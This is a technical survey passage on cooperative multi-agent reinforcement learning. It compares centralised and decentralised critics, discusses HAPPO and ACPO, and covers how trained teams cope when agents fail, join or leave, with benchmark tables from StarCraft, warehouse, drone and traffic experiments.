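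After robot 1's update, the data still come from its old policy. HAPPO corrects for this by multiplying robot 2's advantages by robot 1's new-to-old probability ratio. If robot 1 now goes left with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5, samples in which it went left are weighted by 1.2 and the others by 0.8. Robot 2's average advantage for going left rises from 1 to 2, and its average advantage for going right rises from −1 to −0.8. Robot 2 therefore has a stronger reason to go left than before robot 1's update.

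Kuba and colleagues proved that each full round of updates in an idealised version of the method cannot lower the expected return. The new return is at least

J(old) + Σ [ Lₘ − C · Dₘ ], with C = 4γ · max|A| / (1 − γ)²,

where Lₘ is the estimated gain from agent m's update, given the earlier agents' new policies, and Dₘ is the largest change in agent m's policy at any state, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions). An agent that leaves its policy unchanged contributes exactly zero. If each agent picks the update that makes its own term as large as possible, no term is negative, and the return cannot fall.

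The proof assumes that the agents share one reward and that each agent chooses its actions using the full state. It also requires exact advantages and policies that give every action at least some small probability. The warehouse robots have short-range sensors and cannot see the full state, so the guarantee does not cover them.

The bound is also very cautious. If robots 1 and 2 faced the choice in the table at every step, with γ = 0.9, the largest advantage would be 6 and C would be 2,160. The update with the best guarantee would raise robot 1's probability of going left from 0.5 to only about 0.507. HATRPO therefore replaces the penalty with a limit on the average policy change, and HAPPO replaces it with PPO's clipping. The bound doesn't cover these changes, but *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later showed that both methods' objectives, including HAPPO's clipping,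 fit a more general framework with theoretical guarantees.

HAPPO gives each agent separate parameters because agents that share one policy cannot reliably take different roles. Kuba and colleagues show that the resulting loss in reward can grow exponentially with team size. In one game, n agents that share a policy and have no identifiers earn at most 2/2ⁿ of the best possible reward, which is below 1% for eight agents. In experiments with StarCraft and simulated robots, they reported better results for HAPPO and HATRPO than for MAPPO, IPPO and MADDPG. Training time rises with the number of agents because they update their policies one at a time.

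### Why the state is not enough

COMA's formula uses the true state s, as do many later critics. The state is compact and accurate, and a critic that exists only in a simulator can use it, but the actor has to choose actions without it. In *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) proved that a critic that receives only the state can give a biased gradient under partial observation, and that the bias has no upper limit.

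They compare two joint histories that imply the same probabilities for the hidden state but have different values because the agents behave differently afterwards. A state-only critic has to give both histories the same average value, so it must be wrong about at least one.

The Dec-Tiger problem shows how large the error can be. Two agents face two doors, one of which hides a tiger. At each step, each agent can listen or open a door. If both listen, the team receives a reward of −2, and each agent hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. Opening any door ends the episode. The team receives 20 if both open the safe door, −50 if both open the tiger's door and −100 if they open different doors.

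Suppose both agents listen twice and then each opens the door that seems safer, choosing at random if it heard one sound from each side. At the start, the expected return is −16.175, mainly because the agents often open different doors. If both hear the tiger on the left at the first step, the value rises to about −1.0. If both hear it on the left again, the tiger is there with probability 0.999, and the value rises to 19.93. The total increase of about 36 points comes from the agents becoming more certain of the tiger's position, which does not change.

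A critic that receives only the state has two values, one for each position of the tiger, and by symmetry they are equal. It cannot represent any of this. Lyu and colleagues calculated that such a critic values joint listening at −18.175 in both states. The state looks the same at every step, so the critic cannot tell the first step from the third. Since two of the three steps are for listening, its learning target treats the next step as another round of listening with probability ⅔. This implies three rounds on average instead of two, at a cost of 6 instead of 4. Opening the doors is worth −12.175 on average, which gives −18.175 in total. Yet after both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice, listening once more and then opening the right-hand door is really worth about 17.9. (Lyu and colleagues give 19.93, which omits the cost of listening.)

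Without discounting, and with V equal in both states, listening always has an advantage of −2 + V − V = −2, whatever the agents hear. This advantage doesn't include the value of the information they gain, so Amato expects the actors to learn to open a door without listening first.

A critic that receives both the joint history and the state avoids the bias, because averaging its values over the states that are possible given the history recovers the correct history value:

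Q(**h**, **a**) = E[ Q(**h**, s, **a**) | **h** ].

Giving the critic the state does add noise to the updates. Lyu and colleagues illustrate this with a barista who serves tea without knowing whether the customer wants tea or coffee. The correct value of serving tea is 0, but a critic that receives the customer's preference gives +1 or −1, which is right on average but makes individual updates vary more. In their experiments, critics that received both the state and the history still performed well overall, probably because they are easier to learn than critics that must extract everything from long histories. Amato considers the exact reason an open question. In theory, even a critic with only one agent's history gives the same average gradient, so the theory doesn't settle whether central critics improve results. The next section examines that question.

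State-only critics have often done well in practice because many benchmarks hide little from the agents. In StarCraft, for example, agents can observe much of what matters, and remembering earlier observations helps little. Amato criticises MAPPO for using state-based critics, while Lyu and colleagues class it with the methods that use both state and history. Which description fits depends on the version of MAPPO. A recurrent critic that receives the state and the agent's own observations at every step keeps that agent's history, but a critic that receives only the latest global state does not.

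### Factored and chained critics

Some methods combine a central critic with value factorisation. FACMAC extends MADDPG with a critic that mixes per-agent values, as QMIX does. The mixing does not have to be monotonic because the actors choose the actions. When FACMAC updates an actor, it takes all agents' actions from their current policies, so it avoids the outdated actions that MADDPG uses. DOP's critic is a weighted sum of per-agent values, and each actor is updated with its own agent's value. Despite this simple critic, DOP converges to a local optimum under mild assumptions.

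Agent-chained policy optimisation (ACPO), a 2026 design, addresses a weakness of both HAPPO and MAPPO, which can get stuck in a poor Nash equilibrium. *ACPO* shows that in the matching game described earlier, the schemes behind both methods settle on A, worth 5, instead of C, worth 20, if the agents initially favour A.

ACPO's agents notionally decide in sequence, each taking the earlier agents' action probabilities (φ₁, φ₂ and so on) as an input. Each agent has its own critic, and each critic learns from the next one in the chain. For three agents, the errors that train the actors are

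- agent 1: γ′V₂(s, φ₁) − V₁(s)
- agent 2: γ′V₃(s, φ₁, φ₂) − V₂(s, φ₁)
- agent 3: r + γ′V₁(s′) − V₃(s, φ₁, φ₂)

where γ′ is the cube root of γ, so that one full step still has the ordinary discount. In the matching game, agent 2 learns the best reply to each policy that agent 1 might adopt. Agent 1's choice then looks different, because committing to A leads to a reward of 5 and committing to C leads to 20. With MAPPO or HAPPO, agent 1 would compare its actions against agent 2's current habits, under which C mostly leads to a mismatch.

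*ACPO* proves that a version of its algorithm with exact tables reaches the best joint policy if all agents observe the full state. The proof does not cover partial observation. In tests on the Robotic Warehouse, a newer StarCraft benchmark and simulated robot bodies, ACPO still outperformed strong earlier methods, and its lead grew with the number of agents.

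## Whether centralised training improves results

Researchers adopted central critics before anyone had carefully tested whether they help. The argument for them is that a critic that receives every agent's history and action no longer has to treat teammates' choices as noise, and that better value estimates should produce better actors. Lowe and colleagues, who introduced MADDPG, argued that the extra information eases learning and helps agents coordinate. Later papers credited central critics with faster and more stable training, lower variance and greater robustness. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) traced these claims and found that they rested mostly on intuition, which its own analysis contradicted. The earlier papers had seldom tried the same method with local critics.

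### Two critics, one average gradient

A local critic for agent i estimates Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ), the team's expected return given only that agent's history and action. With fixed policies and enough experience, it converges to the average of the central critic's values over everything agent i cannot observe:

Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) = E[ Q(**h**, **a**) | hᵢ, aᵢ ].

The actor's gradient with a central critic is an average over joint histories and joint actions. This average can proceed in two steps, first over the other agents' histories and actions with hᵢ and aᵢ fixed, then over hᵢ and aᵢ. The term ∇ log πᵢ depends only on hᵢ and aᵢ, so it stays constant in the inner step:

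E[ Q(**h**, **a**) ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) ]
= E[ E[ Q(**h**, **a**) | hᵢ, aᵢ ] ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) ]
= E[ Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) ].

The last line is the gradient that a local critic gives, so the centralised and local critics give the actor the same gradient on average.

The result assumes that both critics are exact for the current policies, which fails in practice, and that they receive histories, because a critic with only the true state can be biased. The 2021 proof also cuts histories to a fixed length, but the 2024 journal version by Lyu and colleagues does not need to. The theorem covers only actor-critic methods, so it does not apply to VDN or QMIX.

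A payoff table known as the Climb Game shows what follows for coordination:

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 1: B | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| Agent 1: C | 0 | 6 | 5 |

If both agents start by choosing at random, agent 1's expected payoff is −6.3 from A, −7.7 from B and 3.7 from C. A local critic learns these three numbers. A central critic learns the whole payoff table, including the 11 for (A, A), but agent 2's random choices determine which entry agent 1 learns from each time, so on average agent 1 learns from the same three numbers. Agent 1 would start to prefer A only if agent 2 already chose it about 65% of the time and split the rest evenly. In 50 runs of each method, agents with either kind of critic settled on (C, C), worth 5, while a single controller choosing both actions always found (A, A). The central critic's table contains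 the best joint action, but the separate actors have no way to use that entry.

### Noise in the actors and error in the critics

The same split shows that a central critic makes individual updates noisier. For each parameter of the actor, its gradient has an extra variance of

E[ Var( Q(**h**, **a**) | hᵢ, aᵢ ) · (∇ log πᵢ)² ],

which is never negative. A local critic has already averaged over the teammates, whereas a central critic passes their variation on to the actor.

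Lyu and colleagues use an example of two agents making breakfast to show that a central critic can increase the variance of the policy gradient without changing its average. One agent picks cereal or pickles and the other picks milk or vodka. Cereal with milk earns 3, pickles with vodka earns 1, and the other combinations earn nothing. If both agents choose at random, a local critic always values cereal at 1.5 and pickles at 0.5. A central critic values cereal at 3 or 0 and pickles at 1 or 0, depending on the drink. The gradient for the first agent's "cereal" score averages 0.25 with either critic, but its variance is 0.56 with the central critic and 0.25 with the local one.

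Hidden observations have the same effect. In another of their examples, each agent receives a random binary observation, and the team earns 10 if each agent's action matches the other's observation, −10 if neither does and 0 otherwise. Neither agent can see the other's observation, so both can only guess. A local critic correctly values every action at 0, while a central critic's values have a variance of 50, all of it due to information the actors cannot act on.

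These comparisons assume critics that score actions. The critics in MAPPO and its independent counterpart, IPPO, instead estimate the state value V, and the advantage contains the reward that the team actually received. That reward brings the teammates' randomness into the update with either critic. In the breakfast game, both critics would learn the value 1 and produce identical updates. The variance result is therefore a weaker argument against MAPPO than it first seems.

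Learned critics also make errors, and central critics handle these better. A local critic has to average over teammates who keep changing, so its estimates go out of date and bootstrapping spreads the error. A central critic learns a separate value for each joint action, so it can adjust more directly when policies change. Lyu and colleagues describe a trade-off in which central critics learn more accurate values than local critics but give noisier updates, and they expected neither to be better in every case. A central critic's input also grows with the team, which is a disadvantage in large systems. Where no simulator can supply joint information, Lyu and colleagues recommend local critics as the default.

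### Experiments with the critic alone

Lyu and colleagues compared centralised and decentralised critics by training the same actor-critic algorithm with each, usually with 20 runs per method and settings chosen by grid search. The two kinds of critic did about equally well on most tasks, including predator-prey games, box pushing and StarCraft battles.

The local critic did better in several other tasks. In Dec-Tiger, the two-door problem from the previous section, agents with a central critic gave up listening and opened an agreed door at once. That earns −15 on average, compared with −16.2 for listening twice and then acting separately, so it is a reasonable response to an unreliable partner. Agents with local critics had steadier partners and learned a better policy. In a maze where agents earn rewards for visiting new squares, agents with a central critic both took the longer path instead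 of splitting up. In a game of catching a moving target, the central critic fell further behind as the grid grew to 12 × 12 and observations became more varied.

Neither critic solved the coordination traps. In one task, two agents could push a heavy box to a near target for 10 points or a far one for 100, and under both methods they learned to choose the near one. Agents trained with a critic that saw only the true state did reach the far target, because the critic's bias happened to push them out of the trap. In a recycling task where robots had to infer each other's battery levels, no critic got them to collect the large items that needed two robots.

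A central critic that received both the state and the joint history did best in a predator-prey task, probably because it is easier to learn. In theory, though, its gradients are noisier than those of the other critics.

### StarCraft and its successor

Much of the early evidence for centralised training came from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a standard set of small battles like those described earlier. QMIX became well known for its results there. In 2020, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues reported that IPPO, which gives each agent a local critic, could match or beat methods such as QMIX on SMAC with little tuning. Lyu and colleagues cite a 2021 study of MAPPO by Yu and colleagues as further evidence that local critics perform strongly.

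These results are limited in two ways. IPPO usually shares parameters, so comparing it with MAPPO tests only the critic's extra input. SMAC was also too easy in one respect, since agents gain little from remembering earlier observations. When Lyu and colleagues ran COMA with different critics on SMAC, the state-only critic did best in most battles.

Ellis and colleagues showed that a policy given only the time step, and so unable to react to the battle, still won a fair share of games on many SMAC maps. They built SMACv2 to correct this. Its battles vary from one episode to the next, so agents have to respond to what they observe.

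Central information appears to matter more in SMACv2. In the *ACPO* experiments, with five runs per method, QMIX had a higher average return than VDN on four of five SMACv2 maps and a slightly lower one on the fifth. The difference was largest in five-against-five battles between zerg units, one of the game's three factions, where QMIX scored 14.3 and VDN 11.8. QMIX's mixing network receives the true state in training and VDN's sum does not, but QMIX can also represent more kinds of team value, so the state may not explain the whole difference.

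ACPO led QMIX and VDN on three of the maps by about half a point, no more than the uncertainty over five runs, and QMIX won both zerg maps. ACPO's clearer lead was in the Robotic Warehouse, where it used the same settings as MAPPO. One experiment tested the source of the gain by giving MAPPO's actors ACPO's predictions of their teammates' action probabilities, without its chain of critics. The result stayed close to plain MAPPO. The extra information was therefore not enough, and the benefit came from how ACPO's chained critics assign credit during training. This is consistent with the equal-gradient theorem, which concerns critics that differ only in their inputs. The experiments did not include IPPO.

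### Measuring against a near-optimal controller

Benchmarks such as StarCraft rank methods against one another without showing how far the best one is from the optimum. Bhustali and colleagues measured that distance in their four-component maintenance problem by comparing each method with a near-optimal central policy. The table gives each method's extra cost relative to that policy, based on the best of ten training runs. The columns show how many of the four components the system needs in order to work.

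| Method | All four | Three | Two | One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central Q-learning over joint actions | 0.4% | 2.9% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| Actor-critic, central critic | 0.2% | 2.2% | 5.6% | 6.3% |
| Actor-critic, local critics | 1.2% | 2.8% | 5.8% | 14.9% |
| MAPPO | 0.1% | 2.1% | 6.8% | 7.4% |
| IPPO | 0.2% | 2.2% | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| QMIX | 0.0% | 1.7% | 4.1% | 12.5% |
| VDN | −0.1% | 1.8% | 7.5% | 15.4% |

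For PPO, the critic's information made little difference. MAPPO's policies cost about 1% less than IPPO's when the system needed only one component, and about 1% more when it needed two. For the plain actor-critic method, the central critic cut the shortfall from 14.9% to 6.3% in the most redundant system. That method learns from a replay buffer, and Bhustali and colleagues suspect that old, poor experience dominates the buffer when good joint actions are rare. This fits the earlier argument about replay, since a central critic can make better use of old records than a local one.

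All the methods with separate actors shared network parameters among agents, so even the ones with local critics had some centralised training. The PPO methods trained for 20 million steps and the others for 2.5 million, so the fair comparisons are within each pair. The table shows the best of ten runs, so it doesn't show how reliable each method is. When one component was needed, IPPO's results varied less from run to run than MAPPO's.

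Separate actors learned some coordination that required no communication. In the best policy from the central-critic method, agents 1 and 2 each repaired their component every five steps, at staggered times, while agents 3 and 4 let their more expensive components fail. Training had fitted the two repair schedules together, though no agent had a clock and each acted on its own estimate of its component's condition. Even the worst result in the table beat the best hand-designed inspection schedule, which cost 39% more than the near-optimal policy when the system needed only one working component.

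Redundancy also shows why value factorisation performs poorly here. Suppose two components have failed, each repair costs 1, and a system failure costs 10. If the system needs both components, repairing both is right. If it needs only one, a single repair is best, but the best-fitting sum of per-agent values still ranks repair above doing nothing for each agent, by the same margin of 4 as when both are needed. Both agents therefore repair, and the team pays 2 instead of 1. The best monotonic fit leads to the same outcome.

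### Too centralised, or not centralised enough?

If a central critic often adds little, one possible reason is that CTDE makes too little use of central information. Zhou and colleagues argued this in 2023 in *Is Centralized Training with Decentralized Execution Framework Centralized Enough for MARL?* CTDE methods usually keep the agents' policies independent throughout training, so agents cannot use one another's information while they explore. Zhou and colleagues' method lets agents exchange advice over a channel during training, then gradually closes the channel.

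One objection is that decentralised execution limits results however the agents are trained. If agents learn to depend on a teammate's observations but must later act without them, training only postpones the drop in performance. The earlier example of two robots and a shelf that only one of them can identify shows this limit.

The reply is right about what agents can know when they act, but it does not show how they should learn. Amato notes that every Dec-POMDP has an optimal joint policy that is deterministic. Agents following such a policy need no shared source of randomness, so a decentralised team can still have an optimal policy at the end of training if each agent is required to have a separate policy. The requirement can, however, make that optimal policy harder to find.

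Bhustali and colleagues' experiments suggest that centralised training improves results. They repeated the Climb Game for 25 rounds and trained each method 30 times. The best possible return was 275, from playing (A, A) every round, and learners that chose a joint action reached it consistently. DCMAC, which gives its actors everyone's observations but lets each choose its action separately, always ended at 175, from (B, B). The game has nothing to observe, so a lack of information cannot explain the difference. Separate execution cannot explain it either, because two agents acting separately could play (A, A) once they had learned it.

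The maintenance problem points the same way. When one component was enough, DCMAC fell 6.8% short of the near-optimal policy even though it had all the information at execution. Its actors could in principle have represented an optimal policy, because a deterministic central policy splits exactly into one function per agent if every agent receives the joint history. The shortfall was therefore a failure of learning. Bhustali and colleagues report an average shortfall of 10.3% for decentralised methods, but that average includes DCMAC, and leaving it out raises the figure to 10.9%. The experiment does not show how much of that 10.9% comes from missing information and how much from learning separately.

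ACPO, with its chained critics, is one attempt to make learning easier while keeping the policies separate. But when agents compute their predecessors' action probabilities one after another, the number of network evaluations grows with the square of the team size, reaching 66 per step for 12 robots.

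## What happens to a fixed-team system when an agent joins or leaves

The methods described so far assume that the same agents train together and then work together. The Dec-POMDP contains a fixed set of agents, and most research has kept to that assumption. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment*, call such settings closed, and found little work on teams whose conditions change. In a real warehouse, robot 3 may run out of battery, or the owner may buy a fourth robot. How much of the trained system survives depends on the kind of change:

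- **During or after training.** A change during training affects the critic, the mixing network and the replay buffer as well as the actors. After training only the actors remain, but so little central information remains with them that the team cannot simply train again on the spot.
- **Between or within episodes.** A team that starts the day with two robots has an unusual size, but a constant one. If a robot stops halfway through an episode, the others also have to take over its unfinished work. Training code usually keeps a placeholder state in the stopped agent's slot, a practice that Cohen, Teng and colleagues (2021), in *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, criticise as wasteful.
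- **Departure or arrival.** A departure leaves work undone. An arrival adds capacity and congestion, and the newcomer needs a policy.
- **A copy or a stranger.** A newcomer that runs a copy of the team's policy behaves in ways the others know. A stranger may not. In *MARL-BattleGrounds* (2026), 24 of 25 agents from other training methods lowered a winning team's score when they replaced one of its members.
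- **Gone or faulty.** A robot that has left frees its square. A robot that breaks down in aisle 4 blocks it, and one that keeps moving at random can disrupt everyone nearby.

### Where the number of agents is built in

Suppose that five agents each observe 30 numbers and choose one of five actions, which the critic receives as five numbers (1 for the chosen action and 0 for the others). A critic that takes every agent's observation and action as input, as MADDPG's does, has 5 × (30 + 5) = 175 inputs. If its first layer has 64 units, as in Lowe and colleagues' networks, that layer has 175 × 64 = 11,200 weights. A sixth agent raises the input to 210 numbers, which requires 35 × 64 = 2,240 new weights. If the designer sets them to zero, the critic gives the same values as before and must then learn what the sixth agent does.

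Adding a sixth agent causes more problems when agents observe their teammates. If 20 of the 30 numbers in each observation describe the four teammates, with five numbers each, the sixth agent adds five numbers to every existing agent's observation. The critic's input then grows to 6 × (35 + 5) = 240, counting 35 observation numbers and 5 action numbers per agent, and the existing actors' input layers become too small. MADDPG has one critic per agent, so the five existing critics need wider input layers and the new agent needs its own critic.

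| Component | Five agents | Six agents | Kept after training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation with five numbers per teammate | 30 inputs | 35 inputs | Yes |
| Identifier, one position per agent | 5 inputs | 6 inputs | Yes |
| Critic that joins observations and actions | 175 inputs | 210 or 240 inputs | No |
| First layer of a QMIX mixing network with 8 units | 40 weights | 48 weights | No |
| VDN's sum | 5 terms | 6 terms | No |
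| Observations and actions in one buffer entry | 175 numbers | 210 or 240 numbers | No |

In QMIX, the hypernetwork that generates the mixing weights has to output 48 numbers instead of 40. Its input, the true state, usually grows too, since it lists every robot. Some newer designs have the same limit. *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) left the competing method HyperMARL out of its team-size test because HyperMARL's architecture cannot take a different number of agents.

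VDN can sum the values of any number of agents, but the total may be wrong. If a newcomer copies a teammate whose value is 0.2, the estimated team value rises by 0.2, even if there are no more shelves to deliver. Further training has to correct this. The error does no harm during execution, because each agent only compares its own values.

Old joint experience in the replay buffer stays useful while policies change because it records every robot's actions. When a sixth robot joins a team of five, the next state also depends on its action, which the old entries lack. Besides being too short, those entries accurately describe only the five-robot warehouse, which is a different environment. After a robot leaves, the old entries also describe a different environment, unless its recorded actions happened not to affect the others.

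When an agent leaves, a designer can keep the critic's input size unchanged by filling the missing agent's 35 inputs with a fixed value. Lamenza, Olivieri de Souza and Endler (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes*, object that a fixed value alone does not distinguish an absent agent from a real reading, and that the network is still tied to a maximum team size. Cohen and colleagues add that when agents can create other agents, the maximum may be unknown, so the designer has to guess a large one.

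### What decentralised execution guarantees

Most of these components are gone once training ends. There is no central controller that could fail, and robot 1 can keep computing its actions whether or not robot 3 is still working. A fully centralised system has neither advantage. *Evaluating Generalization and Transfer Capacity of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Guresti and Ure, 2021) points out that a central controller built from ordinary networks cannot run if the number of agents changes, although one built from graph networks can.

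The actors are guaranteed to keep running only if their inputs keep the same shape and do not come from the agent that left. Observations with one slot per teammate fail the first condition unless something fills the empty slots, and messages from the departed agent fail the second. An ACPO agent that predicts robot 3's action from a stored copy of robot 3's policy would keep accounting for that robot after it left. A network trained with five agent identifiers has no sixth for a newcomer. The newcomer can borrow number 2, but it will then tend to do robot 2's job.

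Even if a policy still runs after the team changes, it may perform badly. Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, argue that CTDE itself makes teams vulnerable, because central information in training lets agents form expectations about teammates they cannot see, and those expectations become false when a teammate malfunctions.

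In a simple demonstration from *Coach-assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), two agents on a 10 × 10 grid had to touch two buttons within 20 steps. The reward was −1 for each step and +5 for each button, and each agent observed only its own position. Agents trained with QMIX learned to take one button each. When one agent then stood still for a whole episode, the other touched its own button and wandered until time ran out.

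The survivor could not see that its partner had failed, but it could have inferred that something had gone wrong when the game continued well after both agents should have done their part, since the game ends as soon as they have. It could have finished the task by walking to the second button after the first, as agents that Zhao and colleagues trained with occasional crashes did. The QMIX agent plausibly had little reason to learn what to do after the first button, since a working partner would already have ended the game.

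Zhao and colleagues also tested QMIX on StarCraft maps. Each unit had a fixed probability of being faulty, and a faulty unit acted at random for the whole battle. With eight units, at least one is faulty in 1 − 0.9⁸ = 57% of battles when the crash probability is 10%, and in 8% when it is 1%. The win rates measured at these two probabilities therefore give a rough estimate of how often the team wins with every unit working and how often it wins with at least one faulty.

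| Battle | Win rate, 1% crashes | Win rate, 10% crashes | Estimate, all working | Estimate, at least one faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots | 67.0% | 56.9% | 68% | 26% |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against the same | 85.3% | 43.6% | 92% | 7% |
| 8 Marines against 5 Zealots | 94.1% | 71.6% | 98% | 52% |
| 8 Stalkers against 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots | 88.6% | 68.6% | 92% | 51% |

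The estimates also predict, to within about two points, the win rates that Zhao and colleagues measured at 5%. In the last two battles, which they designed to give the team strength to spare, a faulty unit roughly halved the team's chances of winning. In the evenly matched second battle, a faulty unit nearly always meant defeat. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because a team with fewer working units is weaker however well it plays. Training with crashes raised the win rate in the second battle only from 43.6% to 51.7%. But faulty units also misled healthy ones. In one replay, a Marine next to a randomly moving teammate stopped acting sensibly too.

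Lamenza and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the effect of having fewer agents from the effect of adapting poorly to their loss. Drones had to collect data from ground sensors by flying over them within a time limit. One policy trained only in teams of five and another in teams of varying size, both using the same kind of network, which can leave out absent drones. In the test, each policy started with five drones, and at every step each drone failed permanently with some probability, except that the last one could not fail. At a probability of 1, four drones fail after the first step and the survivor has to finish alone.

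The policy with varied training kept a high success rate at every failure probability, so one drone is usually enough to finish the job in time. The policy trained only with five drones succeeded much less often as failures became more likely. Its network could represent a smaller team, and a smaller team could do the work, so the drop must come from what the policy had learned. But each policy came from a single training run, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

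Small teams have the least redundancy, and Mguni and colleagues note that a single failure does disproportionate damage when redundancy is low. Their method, which triggers faults at critical moments during training, raised QMIX's final return under faults by 114.9% in a StarCraft battle with three marines and by 9.3% in one with eight.

### The same policy in a team of another size

Guresti and Ure tested how well a policy trained at one team size works at others. All agents ran copies of one small network, which took only the agent's own local observation, so its input never changed shape. They trained this network using PPO and a central critic built from graph networks. They trained teams of several sizes, with three random seeds for each, then ran every trained policy unchanged in teams of every other size.

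In the first task, predators on a 20 × 20 grid hunted prey. The team lost half a point whenever an agent tried to catch prey alone. The table shows the average total reward for some of the team sizes. Rewards are comparable only within a column, since larger teams can earn more.

| Trained with | Run with 2 | Run with 5 | Run with 10 | Run with 20 | Run with 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 agents | −2.0 | 30.3 | 86.5 | 192.4 | 797.3 |
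| 5 agents | 4.6 | 42.0 | 94.6 | 196.4 | 798.1 |
| 20 agents | −11.8 | 22.1 | 84.6 | 194.1 | 794.7 |
| 80 agents | −14.0 | 11.2 | 62.6 | 168.3 | 789.6 |

Adding agents did not hurt performance here, and a policy trained with five agents did better in a team of 80 than one trained with 80. Performance did fall when agents were removed. A policy trained with 20 agents earned about half as much reward in a team of five as one trained with five.

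In the second task, cars had to cross a set of road junctions without colliding, and the table shows the share of successful episodes.

| Trained with | Run with 3 | Run with 5 | Run with 10 | Run with 15 | Run with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cars | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| 5 cars | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 10 cars | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| 20 cars | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

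Policies trained with 20 cars performed no worse when the team shrank to three, but policies trained with three cars failed more than three quarters of the time in a team of 20.

The likely reason is that adding agents makes the predator task easier and the traffic task harder. A policy trained with 80 predators on 400 squares has little need to learn to look for a partner, because one is nearly always close by. With three cars, two seldom reach a junction together, so the policy has little need to learn to give way. In both tasks, policies transferred well to situations easier than those they had trained in and badly to harder ones. Guresti and Ure conclude that training a small team and then enlarging it can be more efficient than training a large one, but their traffic results show that this depends on the task.

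Other evidence fits this reading. Lamenza and colleagues report that in their earlier drone experiments, policies trained with a fixed team size did poorly in smaller teams. The policies worked in teams of the training size or larger, though the larger teams took longer than they should have. *Learning to Contest* (2026) trained six agents to share fairly and ran the same policy with up to 24. Fairness held up well when contention was low, but when contention was high, the measure of unfairness rose from 1.85 to 8.8, out of a maximum of 24, the team size. Rescaling the inputs so that they no longer depended on team size did not help, and neither did training with teams of 4 to 12, so the paper rules out team size itself as the cause.

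Some learned behaviour carries over to larger teams. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Visibility-based Persistent Monitoring* (2020), four robots that had to keep watch over an area learned to leave one at the centre while the others circled the edge at equal intervals. When six robots ran the same policy, one stayed at the centre and five circled, closer together. These robots communicated while they worked, so they did not rely only on their own sensors. In *MATES* (2026), policies trained with eight agents in two navigation and search tasks, and with 64 in a path-finding task, also stayed competitive in larger teams without further training.

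### Copying one agent's policy after training

In Guresti and Ure's tests, all the agents shared one policy, so a newcomer used it too. When agents have trained separate networks, someone has to choose which one the newcomer gets. In *Post-Training Policy Replication*, Takahagi, Motokawa and Sugawara (2026) tested the simplest option, copying one trained agent's network into every member of the new team.

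Their agents collected objects on a 49 × 25 grid, earning 1 point for each object and losing 1 for each collision. Each agent saw a 7 × 7 area and received a map of the region a manager had assigned to it. The earlier version of their system could not change size because its observation had one layer per agent, plus one for obstacles and one for objects, so adding a fifth agent would have increased the number of layers from six to seven. The new version puts all nearby agents in one layer, so there are always three. A second map, which adds up the regions assigned to everyone else, also has a fixed size. Four agents learned equally well with either version, so they apparently did not need to know which teammate was which.

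Takahagi and colleagues then copied each of the four trained policies in turn into teams of three, four and five. They compared the average results with teams of the same size that had trained from scratch with a separate network for each agent.

| Team size | Reward, trained from scratch | Reward, copies | Difference | Objects collected by copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 103.1 | 116.1 | +12.6% | 117.6 |
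| 4 | 141.5 | 131.5 | −7.1% | 134.1 |
| 5 | 145.6 | 140.3 | −3.6% | 145.8 |

The four-agent row shows the effect of copying alone, because the team size did not change. Replacing four different policies with four copies of one reduced the reward by about 7%. Maps of where the agents collected objects suggest that this happened because agents with separate policies had divided their region into smaller patches, whereas copies spread evenly over all of it. The gain for three agents is less impressive than it looks, because the copied policy had trained for 30,000 episodes and the team trained from scratch for only 10,000, and because most of the gain came from fewer collisions.

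The last column shows how a team of copies performs when its size changes. Removing one of four agents lowered the number of objects collected by only 12%, and adding a fifth raised it by only 9%, so each agent collected more when the team was smaller.

These agents learned separately, without a central critic, so the experiment shows little about how central training affects decentralised policies. The agents also still depended on a manager to reassign the regions and send every agent the new combined map whenever the team changed.

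A copied policy can also be trained further. Takahagi and colleagues copied the best of the four policies into a team of five and continued training. After 5,000 episodes this team earned 2.5% more reward than a team trained from scratch for 50,000, which they describe as a reduction in training of up to 90%. That figure leaves out the 30,000 episodes that produced the copied policy. If the four-agent team was trained only to supply that policy, the total is 35,000 episodes and the reduction is 30%. The benefit also shrank with longer training, from 10.9% at 20,000 episodes to 3.1% at 50,000. Retraining began with fully random exploration, and the copied team's rewards were negative at first, so a team could not safely retrain this way while in use.

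## Learning when agents disappear or appear during an episode

In most of the tests in the previous section, the team changed after training. If agents leave or join during training, the algorithm also has to work out what a departing agent's last actions were worth and what value to give an agent that has just arrived.

### Rewards that come after the agent has gone

Cohen and colleagues built a game called Dungeon Escape to study departures. Five agents share a room with three dragons and a door. A green dragon carries the key. An agent can kill this dragon by running into it, but the collision removes the agent too. The team earns 1 point if another agent picks up the key and gets out. The episode ends if the green dragon reaches a portal first. The other two dragons chase the nearest agent.

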